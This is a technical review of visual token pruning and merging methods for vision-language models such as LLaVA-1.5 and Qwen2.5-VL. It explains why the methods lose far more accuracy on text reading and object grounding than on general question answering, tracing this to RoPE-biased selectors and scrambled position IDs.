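# Task dependence of visual token reduction in vision-language models: reading, documents, counting and grounding

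## How visual tokens are reduced, and why tasks might differ

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. Most combine a vision encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors, with a large language model, which processes those vectors in the same stream as the words of the prompt. Each vector represents one patch of the image and is called a visual token. A photograph yields hundreds of visual tokens and a high-resolution page yields thousands. This is usually many more tokens than the question contains, so visual tokens account for most of the computation when the answer is short.

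Token reduction covers any method that gives the language model fewer visual tokens. Researchers have published dozens of such methods since 2024, and many report that removing half, three quarters or even nine tenths of the visual tokens has little effect on general visual question answering (everyday questions about photographs). Performance drops far more on other tasks. The survey *Reducing Token Redundancy in LVLMs* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing 70–80% of the tokens for general questions and captions, but at most 40% for text recognition, documents and grounding (giving the location of a described object).

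Those figures are advice rather than measurements, and they don't explain why the tasks differ. Reduction may remove information needed for the answer, or the selector, the rule that decides which tokens to keep, may choose badly. The remaining tokens may also lose information about their positions in the image. Finally, answering the everyday questions may not require the lost detail, in which case part of the reported redundancy is due to the choice of benchmark questions rather than the images.

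### From an image to 576 tokens

The usual test model in this literature is LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built from openly available parts in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Much stronger models have since appeared, but LLaVA-1.5 is simple enough to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the encoder's full name as CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, which means that it accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into square patches 14 pixels wide. Each side of the image therefore has 336 / 14 = 24 patches, and the whole image has 24 × 24 = 576.

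The encoder outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors, which is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. The tokens enter the language model row by row, from the top left of the image to the bottom right, so a patch directly below another comes 24 places later in the sequence. Each token also has a position ID, a number that gives its place in the sequence and so, indirectly, its patch's place in the image.

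The number of visual tokens grows with the area of the image. A 672 × 672 pixel image split into 14 × 14 pixel patches produces 48 × 48 = 2,304 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA, also encodes a shrunken copy of the whole image, which brings the total to 2,880.

Nearly all the computation takes place in the language model. Shang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-PruMerge*, put the CLIP encoder at 0.3 billion parameters, against 7 billion or more for the language models that it feeds. For one layer of the language model, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

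4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm,

where n is the number of tokens, d the width of each vector and m the width of the layer's feed-forward block. Papers on token reduction usually stress the squared term, which comes from attention, the operation that compares every token with every other. At the size of LLaVA-1.5 that term is minor. With n = 576, d = 4,096 and m = 11,008, one layer costs about 93 billion operations, and the squared term contributes 3% of them. Even at 2,880 tokens its share is only 13%. Cost therefore falls roughly in proportion to the tokens removed. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, use the same approximation, parameters multiplied by tokens, and point out that a 4-billion-parameter model with all its visual tokens costs about as much to run as an 8-billion-parameter model with half of them.

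### Families of reduction methods

Pruning inside the language model set off the current wave of work. Chen and colleagues found that, after the second layer of LLaVA-1.5, an average image token receives only 0.21% of the attention that goes to an average token of the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input. Their method, FastV, runs the first layers on the full sequence, ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive, and discards the lowest-ranked share before the remaining layers. It needs no retraining.

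Chen and colleagues (2024) found that removing half of the image tokens after layer 2, a method they call FastV, cut computation by 45% with almost no loss in accuracy. The average score over four benchmarks went from 69.8 to 69.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and stayed at 73.6 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The saving is close to a simple estimate in which two of 32 layers run at full length and 30 at half length, leaving (2 + 15) / 32, or 53%, of the work. The benchmarks were two captioning sets, a set of photograph questions that require outside knowledge, and a set of college-exam questions. Chen and colleagues also tested reading with OCR-VQA, where the larger model held its score of 0.55, but that test uses book covers, which have large print. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) later found in *Feather the Throttle* that FastV fails at locating objects.

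Other methods select tokens after the vision encoder and before the language model. *VisionZip* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses attention inside the encoder. CLIP has an extra "class" token that summarises the whole image, and VisionZip keeps the patches to which this token attends most, then merges the rest into a few additional tokens. PruMerge (Shang and colleagues) starts from the same attention scores but keeps only outliers, with scores more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, so it keeps more tokens for a crowded image than for a plain one. It then merges the discarded tokens into their nearest kept neighbours. Both methods are question-blind, meaning they make the same choice whatever the user asks.

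Selecting tokens early saves more time. When Yang and colleagues cut LLaVA-NeXT's visual tokens from 2,880 to 160, VisionZip reduced the delay before the first output token from 218 to 28 milliseconds. FastV, whose first layers still process every token, reduced it only to 119 milliseconds.

Papers disagree on whether FastV uses the question. Yang and colleagues class it among methods that do, while Yuan and colleagues call it text-agnostic. Part of the confusion comes from differences in how tokens are scored. Chen and colleagues describe averaging the attention from all other tokens, whereas Endo and colleagues rank by the attention from the last text token, which comes after the question and can reflect it.

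Other methods select tokens for variety rather than importance. *DivPrune* (Alvar, Singh and colleagues, 2025) seeks the subset of tokens whose two most similar members are as different as possible. It builds the subset greedily, at each step adding the token farthest from those already chosen. DART, introduced in *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), achieves a similar result with less computation. It picks a few pivot tokens, no more than 2% of the total, and keeps the tokens least similar to them. Wen and colleagues based their case for this approach partly on evidence that random pruning, an awkward baseline for the field ever since, outscored FastV and another attention-based method, SparseVLM, on some benchmarks when 88.9% of tokens were removed.

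Merging combines tokens instead of discarding them. ToMe, the method from *Token Merging* (2022), predates FastV and works inside the vision encoder. At each layer it splits the tokens into two alternating groups, links every token in one group to its closest match in the other, and averages the most similar pairs, with a correction for how many patches each merged token represents. On ImageNet, where the task is to name the main subject of a photograph, the full encoder scored 86.0%. With 98% of the tokens removed, it scored 84.3% using merging and 79.2% using random pruning. Merging loses information only where it averages tokens that differ, so it probably loses less in a patch of sky than in two adjacent digits.

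Pooling also averages, but over fixed neighbourhoods regardless of content. DeCo, for example, pools patches before they reach the language model. Downsampling shrinks the image itself before encoding. An encoder that accepts variable sizes and uses 14-pixel patches would turn a 168 × 168 pixel image into 12 × 12 = 144 tokens. Pooling and downsampling make the whole image coarser, whereas pruning keeps the detail in some regions and drops others entirely.

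### What the benchmarks measure

The table lists the benchmarks that recur in this literature, grouped by task.

| Task | Benchmark | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | VQAv2 | Short open questions about photographs | Agreement with ten human answers; three matches earn full credit |
| General | GQA | Questions about objects, attributes and spatial relations | Exact-match accuracy |
| General | MMBench | Multiple-choice questions on many skills | Share correct under every rotation of the options |
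| General | MME | Yes/no questions in 14 subtasks | Sum of subtask scores |
| General | POPE | "Is there a chair in the image?" | F1 or accuracy |
| Text-rich | TextVQA | Signs, labels and packaging in photographs | As VQAv2 |
| Text-rich | OCRBench | 1,000 questions on text recognition and documents | Number of outputs that contain the correct string |
| Text-rich | DocVQA | Scanned forms, letters and reports | Edit-distance similarity to the correct answer |
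| Text-rich | ChartQA | Values and comparisons in charts | Accuracy, with a 5% tolerance on numbers |
| Counting | TallyQA | "How many…" questions | Accuracy on the exact number |
| Grounding | RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg | A phrase that picks out one object | Share of boxes that overlap the correct box by at least half |

For RefCOCO, "overlap" means the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Of the three variants, RefCOCO allows spatial descriptions such as "the man on the left", RefCOCO+ concentrates on appearance, and RefCOCOg has longer descriptions.

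TextVQA scores can be misleading because many evaluations add the output of a separate text-recognition program to the prompt, so the model can copy an answer that it could not have read from its visual tokens. Endo and colleagues leave that text out, and they attribute the much smaller TextVQA losses in earlier papers to its inclusion. MME's total score combines subtasks that include existence, counting, position and colour, so the total can stay steady while scores on the subtasks relevant here change.

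*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes its three sets of 3,000 questions, each with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The absent objects are chosen at random in one set and are common objects in another. In the hardest set, they are objects that tend to appear alongside those present, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). It gives no direct credit for a correct "no", so answering "yes" every time earns an F1 of 67 and answering "no" every time earns zero, although both strategies are right on half of the questions.

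### Retained performance and what an average hides

Researchers usually summarise a method by its retained performance, the score after reduction divided by the same model's score with all tokens. A model that falls from 80 to 76 retains 95%. They then average this figure over their benchmarks, so the result depends heavily on which benchmarks they chose. Suppose a method retains 98% on each of nine general benchmarks and 12% on one grounding benchmark. Its average is (9 × 98 + 12) / 10 = 89.4%, which looks like a mild, general decline. Without the grounding benchmark, the average would be 98%.

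Published results show the same spread. Yang and colleagues ran FastV on LLaVA-1.5 with 64 tokens and reported an average of 75.6% over eleven benchmarks. The individual figures ranged from 55.9% on POPE to 93.7% on MMMU, a set of college-exam questions.

Both ends of that range can mislead. MMMU is mostly multiple choice, and LLaVA-1.5 scores only 36.3 on it with all its tokens. Blind guessing would score roughly 25, so a model that ignored both the image and the question would still "retain" nearly 70% of that score. On POPE, the F1 score fell from 85.9 to 48.0, below the score for always answering "yes". Most of the answers could still have been right. A model that confirms only a third of the objects present, and is right in 90% of its "yes" answers, has an F1 of about 48 and an accuracy of about 65%. The drop may come as much from a shift towards answering "no" as from a general rise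 in errors.

In a sharper example from the original FastV paper, Chen and colleagues also tried dropping 75% of the tokens at random before the language model. Scores on Nocaps, a captioning set, fell from 99.8 to 27.2, while MMMU rose slightly from 34.8 to 35.1. Retained performance averaged 78% over all four benchmarks, but no single benchmark was near that figure. The difference is not simply between captioning and reasoning, because Flickr30k, a captioning set with the same scoring method, kept 90% of its score under the same treatment. Something particular to Nocaps, perhaps a change in the form of the captions, probably accounts for part of the fall.

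### A toy model of task dependence

Pruning could affect tasks differently even if every token were equally informative, because some answers need all of a particular set of tokens. Suppose random pruning keeps each token with probability p, the keep ratio. If a four-digit invoice number covers four patches and losing any one makes it unreadable, the number stays readable with probability p⁴. At a keep ratio of 25%, that is about 0.4%.

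Other questions can be answered from any one of many tokens. A dog that fills a tenth of the picture covers about 60 patches. If any one of them is enough to show that a dog is present, the evidence is lost only when all 60 are removed. If each patch is removed independently with probability 0.75, the chance of that is 0.75⁶⁰, or about 3 in 100 million.

Counting combines the two conditions, because the model needs at least one patch from every object. If each patch is kept independently with probability p, and eight birds cover three separate patches each, the chance that every bird keeps at least one patch is [1 − (1 − p)³]⁸.

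| Keep ratio | All of 4 tokens survive | Each of 8 small objects keeps a token | At least 1 of 60 tokens survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 6% | 34% | over 99.99% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 1.2% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.003% | 99.8% |

The values in the middle column depend heavily on object size. If each bird covered 20 patches instead of three, a keep ratio of 25% would preserve at least one patch from each of the eight birds 97% of the time. A counting benchmark made up of large objects could therefore look as robust as general question answering.

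Under this model, random pruning should do only moderate harm to the grounding of large objects, as long as the surviving tokens keep their positions. For an object that fills a square of 8 by 8 patches, the chance of losing every token along a given side at a keep ratio of 25% is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Even if the tokens along all four sides were lost, a box drawn around the inner 6 by 6 patches would overlap the true box by 36/64, or 56%, which RefCOCO counts as correct. If grounding of large objects did collapse, a poor selector or damaged position information would be a more likely cause than the number of tokens lost.

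Resolution also limits what a model can read. When an A4 page is scaled to fit into 336 pixels, each patch covers about 12 millimetres of paper, or two to three lines of ordinary print, and letters are roughly two pixels high. LLaVA-1.5 could not read such a page even with all 576 tokens, so a low score on dense documents is weak evidence about the effect of pruning unless the unreduced model could do the task.

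The toy model's weakest assumption is that each token holds only the content of its own patch. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and attention mixes information between patches in each layer. A removed token's content may therefore remain in other tokens. Yang and colleagues found that the encoder concentrates information in a small number of "proxy" tokens, often in the background. In one of their examples, the token most relevant to a person lies on the road, some distance away.

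Yang and colleagues tested the idea on TextVQA with SparseVLM, which uses the question to choose its tokens. With 64 of the 576 tokens kept, the model scored 51.1. When they first removed the 50 tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder, the score fell to 46.4, although SparseVLM could still choose from the other 526. When SparseVLM could choose only from the 128 tokens that VisionZip ranked highest, the score rose to 52.5. Mixing can therefore preserve the information needed for an answer even after the patches that showed it are removed. It also means that a selector can keep exactly the patches that cover an object and still miss much of what the encoder recorded about it.

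## Pruning by attention on twelve benchmarks: localization collapses, most scores barely move

The early evidence for FastV came mainly from captions, knowledge questions and exam questions, none of which require the model to locate an object. Endo and colleagues tested FastV on twelve benchmarks, including four for grounding (which they call localization). When they removed 75% of the visual tokens, scores on seven benchmarks fell by less than 8%. TextVQA scores, measured without recognised text in the prompt, fell by 42%, and grounding scores fell by 86–91%. Much of the grounding loss occurred because FastV's selector keeps mostly tokens from the bottom of the image.

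### One selector, twelve scores

Endo and colleagues tested a model that joins a SigLIP vision encoder, which like CLIP learned by matching images with text, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. They trained the model on the LLaVA-1.5 instruction data and left the encoder unchanged. To prune, they ranked visual tokens by the attention from the last text token and removed 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of them after layer 3 of the language model. Their computation figures fit a grid of 27 × 27 patches, or 729 visual tokens, so removing 75% leaves about 182.

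Four of the benchmarks are new to this report. OCID-Ref tests grounding in cluttered scenes made for robotics, and VizWiz consists of photographs taken by blind people. VSR asks yes/no questions about spatial relations, and AI2D asks multiple-choice questions about science diagrams. The table combines the scores from the supplement to Endo and colleagues' paper with the relative losses from the paper itself.

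| Benchmark | All tokens | 50% removed | 75% removed | Relative loss at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 60.9 | 36.1 | 6.7 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCO+ | 55.0 | 33.1 | 6.1 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCOg | 56.3 | 29.5 | 5.1 | 91.0% |
| OCID-Ref | 40.7 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 86.0% |
| TextVQA | 54.9 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 42.0% |
| VQAv2 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 7.9% |
| GQA | 63.3 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 7.7% |
| VizWiz | 59.3 | 58.4 | 56.3 | 5.1% |
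| POPE | 87.4 | 86.8 | 83.2 | 4.8% |
| TallyQA | 59.3 | 59.2 | 57.1 | 3.7% |
| AI2D | 54.3 | 53.5 | 52.4 | 3.5% |
| VSR | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.1% |

Grounding accuracy fell roughly linearly towards zero as more tokens were removed. Removing half of the tokens lowered the average grounding score by 45%. This is odd, because most of a photograph is background for any one phrase, and a good selector could discard the background first. Endo and colleagues therefore suspected that the selector caused the drop, rather than the number of tokens removed.

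The small loss on VSR in the table is not reassuring, because guessing accounts for much of the score, as it does on MMMU. VSR questions have two possible answers, so the full model's 63.3 is only about 13 points above chance.

### Why the selector favours the bottom of the image

Llama 2 encodes position with rotary position embedding (RoPE). Attention compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another. RoPE splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position ID. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the score before scaling is

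Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ cos((m − n)θⱼ + φⱼ),

where j numbers the pairs, aⱼ and bⱼ are their lengths, θⱼ is the speed at which pair j rotates and φⱼ is the angle between the two before rotation. Position enters only through the distance m − n.

If the query and key point the same way in every pair, every φⱼ is zero and all the cosines equal 1 at distance zero. As the distance grows, the fast pairs go out of phase and begin to cancel. With Llama 2's 64 pairs per attention head, the average cosine is about 0.55 at a distance of 30 and about 0.2 at a distance of 750. Real queries and keys don't align this neatly, so the average tends to decay with distance, but content can override that tendency.

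The question follows the image, so the last text token is much closer in the sequence to the bottom of the image than to the top. On a 27 × 27 grid read row by row, the top-left patch comes 728 places before the bottom-right one. The bottom patches receive more attention simply because they are closer. With 75% of tokens removed after layer 3, the average kept token lay 80.7% of the way down the image. An unbiased selector would average 50%, and one that kept only the bottom quarter would average 87.5%.

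The ranking step turns a modest bias toward later tokens into a much larger one. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured this on LLaVA-1.5 by fitting the curve μe^(σx), where x runs from 0 at the first visual token to 1 at the last. For FastV on VQAv2, σ was 0.91 for attention, so the last token receives about 2.5 times as much as the first. For how often FastV keeps a token, σ was 2.56, so the last token is kept about 13 times as often as the first. A token needs only a slightly higher score than the others to be kept, so a small, consistent advantage decides many close cases. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend in three other attention-based methods, including SparseVLM.

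Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had tested LLaVA-1.5 on 8,910 POPE questions and independently found that FastV tends to keep tokens late in the sequence. An example in *ASAP* (2026) shows how this can affect counting. FastV keeps the lowest patches of a street scene, and the model misses a distant third car.

The bias is stronger in some measurements than in others. *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* (2025) describes a preference for both the beginning and the end of the visual sequence. *LearnPruner* (2026) reports that attention from text tokens rises much more gently along the sequence than attention from visual tokens. Papers that implement FastV's scoring differently may therefore measure biases of different strength.

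Zhao and colleagues identified a second cause. LLaVA-1.5 pads photographs to make them square, and the blank padding receives a lot of attention. Excluding padding tokens raised FastV's average on VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA from 62.0 to 64.2. Correcting for position raised it to 64.0, and doing both raised it to 64.6. The two gains overlap, probably because some of the padding on landscape photographs is at the bottom.

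### Pruning at later layers

Endo and colleagues repeated the 75% reduction after layers 8, 16 and 24. Average grounding accuracy was 5.9 when they pruned after layer 3 and 23.3 after layer 8, and pruning after layer 16 or later did little harm. The preference for tokens at the bottom of the image weakened in deeper layers, and the kept tokens began to cluster around the object named in the question. Endo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the early bias arises because the shallow layers of language models rely more on nearby words.

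Pruning later saves less computation. Pruning after layer 3 avoids 68% of the computation on visual tokens, and pruning after layer 8 avoids 56%. By the same formula, the saving would be roughly 38% after layer 16 and 19% after layer 24.

Earlier work attributed the advantage of late pruning to image tokens being less redundant in shallow layers. To test whether poor token selection could also explain it, Endo and colleagues recorded the tokens chosen after layer 3 and after layer 8, using a version of the ranking without RoPE. They then ran the language model on each set alone, from its first layer onwards. RefCOCO accuracy was 16.3 with the layer-3 tokens and 29.8 with the layer-8 tokens. Neither run included the discarded tokens at any layer, so the difference must come from which tokens each layer selected.

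A second comparison in the same data supports the same conclusion. Letting the language model process the whole image for eight layers before pruning gave no measurable benefit on RefCOCO. Accuracy was 29.2, compared with 29.8 when the model received only the selected tokens.

*Reroute, Don't Remove* (Yang, Lo and Liu, 2026) tracked one token on the object described as "man in green shirt". Its attention ranked at the 11th percentile at layer 3, where FastV prunes, at the 25th at layer 8, and at the 97th by layer 25. Selecting tokens by attention at an early layer would therefore have discarded one that later received some of the highest attention.

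### Why the other scores survive

If FastV discards most of the upper image, its good results on GQA and VQAv2 need an explanation. Endo and colleagues give the example of a photograph and the question "what animal is in front of the trees?" FastV removed every token that covered the trees, and the model still gave the right answer, a cow. The first three layers might have copied information about the trees into tokens that FastV kept, or the model might not have needed that information because tokens covering the cow remained.

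Endo and colleagues tested whether scores hold up under FastV because the language model's first three layers copy information from the visual tokens that are later discarded. For each question in the eight benchmarks outside grounding, they saved the list of tokens that FastV kept, then ran the model again and deleted all the others before the language model received them. Scores fell little or not at all, so this early copying does not explain why they hold up.

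The test does not rule out mixing between patches inside the vision encoder. Tokens from the bottom of the image may already contain a coarse description of the rest, so the model could answer a question from those tokens even if the bottom of the image alone does not contain the answer. Covering the upper part of the image before encoding would test for this.

The study also tested the language model with no visual tokens, and scores dropped substantially on every benchmark except VizWiz and AI2D. Such a drop shows only that the image helps, though researchers often take it as proof that a benchmark tests vision. A question such as "what sport is this?" may be impossible to answer without the picture but easy to answer from a blurred copy. A benchmark full of such questions would show a large gap between the full image and no image but almost no gap between 729 tokens and 182 poorly chosen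 ones, as most of the general benchmarks in the study did.

Endo and colleagues conclude that most of these benchmarks do not require a detailed understanding of the image. The average scores support this well, but some individual questions did depend on the discarded tokens. On GQA, replacing FastV's selector with an evenly spaced grid of tokens cut the drop in score from 7.7% to 2.4% with nearly the same amount of computation. The faulty selection had lowered the score by only a few points, which a reader could easily dismiss as the normal effect of compression.

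### Repairing the selector

In the first repair, Endo and colleagues ranked tokens by the last text token's attention, calculated without RoPE, while the model itself continued to use RoPE. They compared this with two selectors that ignore the question. One keeps every second patch in each direction, which leaves a uniform grid of 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The other selects tokens that have many similar neighbours and are far from other such tokens. A final version adds a sparser grid of every third patch to the tokens chosen without RoPE.

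The table gives the average over the four grounding benchmarks and the TextVQA score. Without pruning, these are 53.2 and 54.9.

| Selector | Grounding, pruned after layer 3 | TextVQA, layer 3 | Grounding, pruned after layer 8 | TextVQA, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention ranking | 5.9 | 31.8 | 23.3 | 45.0 |
| Ranking without RoPE | 16.7 | 41.6 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Local density | 23.9 | 39.9 | 23.6 | 40.2 |
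| Uniform grid | 28.0 | 41.4 | 30.3 | 42.2 |
| Ranking without RoPE plus sparse grid | 27.2 | 46.6 | 35.6 | 51.7 |

Removing RoPE from the ranking almost tripled grounding accuracy when pruning after layer 3 with the same number of tokens. The uniform grid, which ignores both the image and the question, did even better, so attention at that depth locates the object poorly even after the correction. On OCID-Ref, however, the corrected ranking scored 22.9 and the grid 20.6. Endo and colleagues suggest that cluttered scenes require many tokens in one place, whereas the simpler scenes in RefCOCO benefit more from even coverage.

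After layer 8, the combined selector was best on both measures. Part of its advantage comes from keeping more tokens, so it saves 50% of the computation, compared with 55–56% for the others.

The full method, FEATHER, prunes twice. It applies the combined selector after layer 8, then ranks the remaining tokens without RoPE after layer 16 and discards most of them. In the more aggressive of its two settings, about 24 tokens (3.3% of the original number) remain for the second half of the model. Endo and colleagues compared FEATHER with FastV and with PyramidDrop, which also prunes in stages but uses the original ranking.

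| Method | Computation saved | Grounding average | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| FastV | 68% | 5.9 | 31.8 |
| PyramidDrop | 65% | 28.9 | 47.1 |
| FEATHER | 64% | 39.3 | 51.4 |
| FastV | 45% | 29.1 | 45.8 |
| PyramidDrop | 46% | 46.6 | 53.8 |
| FEATHER | 48% | 49.7 | 54.6 |

With a similar amount of computation, the redesigned method reduced the grounding loss from 89% to 26% and the TextVQA loss from 42% to 6%. In the gentler setting, the losses were 7% for grounding and less than 1% for TextVQA. Pruning reduced running time less than it reduced arithmetic. Running all the benchmarks took 15.7 GPU-hours with the aggressive version of FEATHER and 20.3 without pruning, a reduction of 23%.

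The comparison holds total computation roughly constant, but the number of tokens at each depth differs. FEATHER keeps every token through the first eight layers, while FastV does so for only three. When Endo and colleagues pruned to about a quarter of the tokens after layer 3, even their best selector, the uniform grid, retained only 53% of the grounding score. For large objects, the toy model in the previous section would suggest a smaller loss, since a uniform grid leaves tokens near every edge. Lost detail may explain part of the drop, and a model trained only on complete grids may also handle a sparse one badly.

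### Results on other models

The near-total collapse depends partly on the encoder. When Endo and colleagues combined SigLIP with a second encoder, DINOv2, FastV's grounding average with 75% of tokens removed after layer 3 was 27.2, compared with 5.9 for SigLIP alone. The repairs still helped, raising the average to 37.2 without RoPE in the ranking, 38.3 with the uniform grid and 46.3 with the combination.

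Zhao and colleagues got less encouraging results when they removed RoPE from FastV's ranking on LLaVA-1.5, at a budget of 128 tokens. The average over ten benchmarks was 58.4, compared with 59.6 for ordinary FastV and 62.5 for their own correction, which divides attention by the fitted position trend and excludes padding. None of the ten benchmarks tests grounding, where Endo and colleagues found their largest gain, but the results conflict with their smaller gains. Removing RoPE lowered the VQAv2 score from 73.2 to 69.7 in the later test, whereas it had raised the score from 72.7 to 76.0 in the original. Endo and colleagues warn that removing RoPE may distort the attention scores in other ways.

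Wen and colleagues made FastV keep a fixed number of tokens from each window of the image, which spreads them more evenly. With 75% of tokens removed, this raised its average retained performance on eight benchmarks, mostly of general questions, from 89.8% to 93.2%, still below the 95.0% for random pruning. On the RefCOCO family, with 77.8% removed, the same change raised retained performance only from 18.8% to 20.2%, and random pruning reached 23.2%. Nearly all the grounding scores are multiples of 1/101, which suggests about a hundred examples per split, so the order of the methods is uncertain, though the size of the loss is not. Because grounding also collapses when the kept tokens are spread over the whole image, bias toward the bottom of the image cannot be the only cause. Damage to the tokens' position information is another possible cause, although in *Nüwa* (2026) a repair to the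 position scheme improved FastV's grounding by only 1.8% and 3.2% in two settings.

Newer models show much the same weakness. Yang, Lo and Liu tested FastV on the RefCOCO family with 77.8% of tokens removed, averaged over the layers to which pruning applies. LLaVA-1.5 kept 19.8% of its unpruned performance, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 21.9% and Qwen3.5-9B kept 19.5%. The cause may differ between models. The distance argument for Llama 2 does not carry over directly to Qwen2.5-VL, because that model gives image tokens separate row and column positions instead of one running number, which puts the top and bottom of the image much closer together.

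Yang, Lo and Liu then let discarded tokens skip some layers and become eligible for selection again later. At the same average budget, retained performance rose from 21.9% to 29.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 19.5% to 55.9% on Qwen3.5. The modest gain on Qwen2.5-VL suggests that reconsidering discarded tokens solves only part of the problem. The larger gain on Qwen3.5 is harder to interpret because that model includes recurrent layers, which process the sequence in order and may work less well when tokens are removed from it.

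Retraining tests more directly whether a model simply cannot cope with missing tokens. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 282,000 examples with pruning switched on, keeping each method's selection rule fixed. Before this training, PyramidDrop at an average keep ratio of 20% retained 87% of unpruned performance on general and reasoning tasks. The published averages imply that it retained only 43% on reading and grounding together. After training, the figures were about 100% and 75%, so the model could use the surviving tokens much better than its first results suggested. A single RefCOCO image in *CAR* (2026) fits this account. With about 90% of tokens removed, Qwen2.5-VL gave the remaining tokens only 57% of the attention they had received in the full model, and it placed its box on the wrong sheep. Increasing the attention to those tokens, without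 changing which ones were kept, moved the box back to the right sheep.

Training recovered less when fewer tokens were kept. At a keep ratio of 10%, it raised PyramidDrop's implied average for reading and grounding from 21% to 40%. Yin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to lost information, but part of it may come from discarding useful tokens that a better selector would have kept. PACT, which merges similar tokens as well as pruning, reached about 56% after the same training at the same keep ratio.

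## Locating objects when position information is damaged

Pruning even a few visual tokens can sharply reduce grounding accuracy if it changes the position IDs of the tokens that remain. In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed 1% of the visual tokens from MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model that locates objects well. Its RefCOCO accuracy fell from 87.35 to 18.58, while its GQA score fell only from 59.6 to 58.77. MiniGPT-v2 represents an image with 256 tokens, so 1% is two or three of them. Losing so few tokens doesn't explain the drop in RefCOCO accuracy, which came from the changed position IDs. Restoring the original IDs can recover most of the lost accuracy when half of the tokens remain, but much less when a quarter or a tenth remain.

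### How pruning scrambles position IDs

An unpruned model numbers its visual tokens in reading order, so each ID corresponds to one patch. Many pruning methods select tokens first and number them afterwards, which can go wrong in two ways. The table shows the IDs for an image with five tokens, v1 to v5.

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Shuffled, nothing removed | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
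| v2 and v4 removed, the rest renumbered | 1 | – | 2 | – | 3 |
| v2 and v4 removed, original IDs kept | 1 | – | 3 | – | 5 |

In the shuffled example, a selector gives the five tokens scores of 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Code that picks the highest scores often returns the tokens from highest score to lowest, here v4, v1, v5, v2, v3, and the language model then numbers them from 1. All five tokens are kept, but each has the wrong ID. In the renumbered example, the surviving tokens stay in order, but their IDs shift, so tokens that were two places apart become neighbours.

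On a real image, shifted position IDs mix up rows and columns. If a method removes half of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens evenly and renumbers the rest, the IDs of vertical neighbours end up about 12 apart instead of 24. In the unpruned model, a gap of 12 corresponds to half the width of the image.

Shuffling probably explains the 1% result, because if MiniGPT-v2's tokens had stayed in order, removing three of them could not have moved any position ID by more than three. Sorting the selected tokens back into reading order would therefore have prevented most of the damage in that case.

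To separate the effect of wrong position IDs from the effect of missing tokens, Chien and colleagues shuffled and shifted the IDs in LLaVA while keeping every token. Both changes substantially lowered RefCOCO accuracy but had little effect on GQA. They also kept every second token of LLaVA-1.5 and renumbered the remaining tokens, which shifts the IDs without shuffling them. The model then retained 15% of its RefCOCO performance, compared with 85% when the tokens kept their original IDs.

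### Why grounding depends on the IDs

LLaVA writes bounding box coordinates as text, so it has to infer where the object's tokens lie in the image. It can get this information from the position IDs, and possibly also from the tokens' content, because the vision encoder has its own position signal for each patch.

Chien and colleagues checked the second source by training a linear classifier on the output of individual encoder layers to predict which patch a vector came from. The classifier was right for 98.37% of patches at layer 1, 61.92% at layer 12, 7.30% at layer 17 and 2.61% at layer 23, which supplies LLaVA's visual tokens. They conclude that the language model relies mainly on its own position IDs.

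The encoder's output may still contain each patch's rough location, despite the classifier's low score. A classifier that could narrow each patch down to a 6 by 6 block would score only about 2.8%, compared with 0.17% for guessing among all 576 patches. A nonlinear classifier might recover more. However, the damage from changing the IDs suggests that LLaVA makes little use of whatever position information remains.

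Experiments in *Nüwa*, by Huang, Ma and colleagues, help explain why damaged position information harms grounding more than general question answering. The experiments kept all of LLaVA-1.5's tokens but blocked attention between visual tokens in eight of the language model's 32 layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 8–15 lowered RefCOCO accuracy from 58.30 to 2.64, while GQA fell only from 61.9 to 55.2. The distances between visual tokens' position IDs enter the calculation through this attention, so a task that relies on it should suffer more when the distances are wrong.

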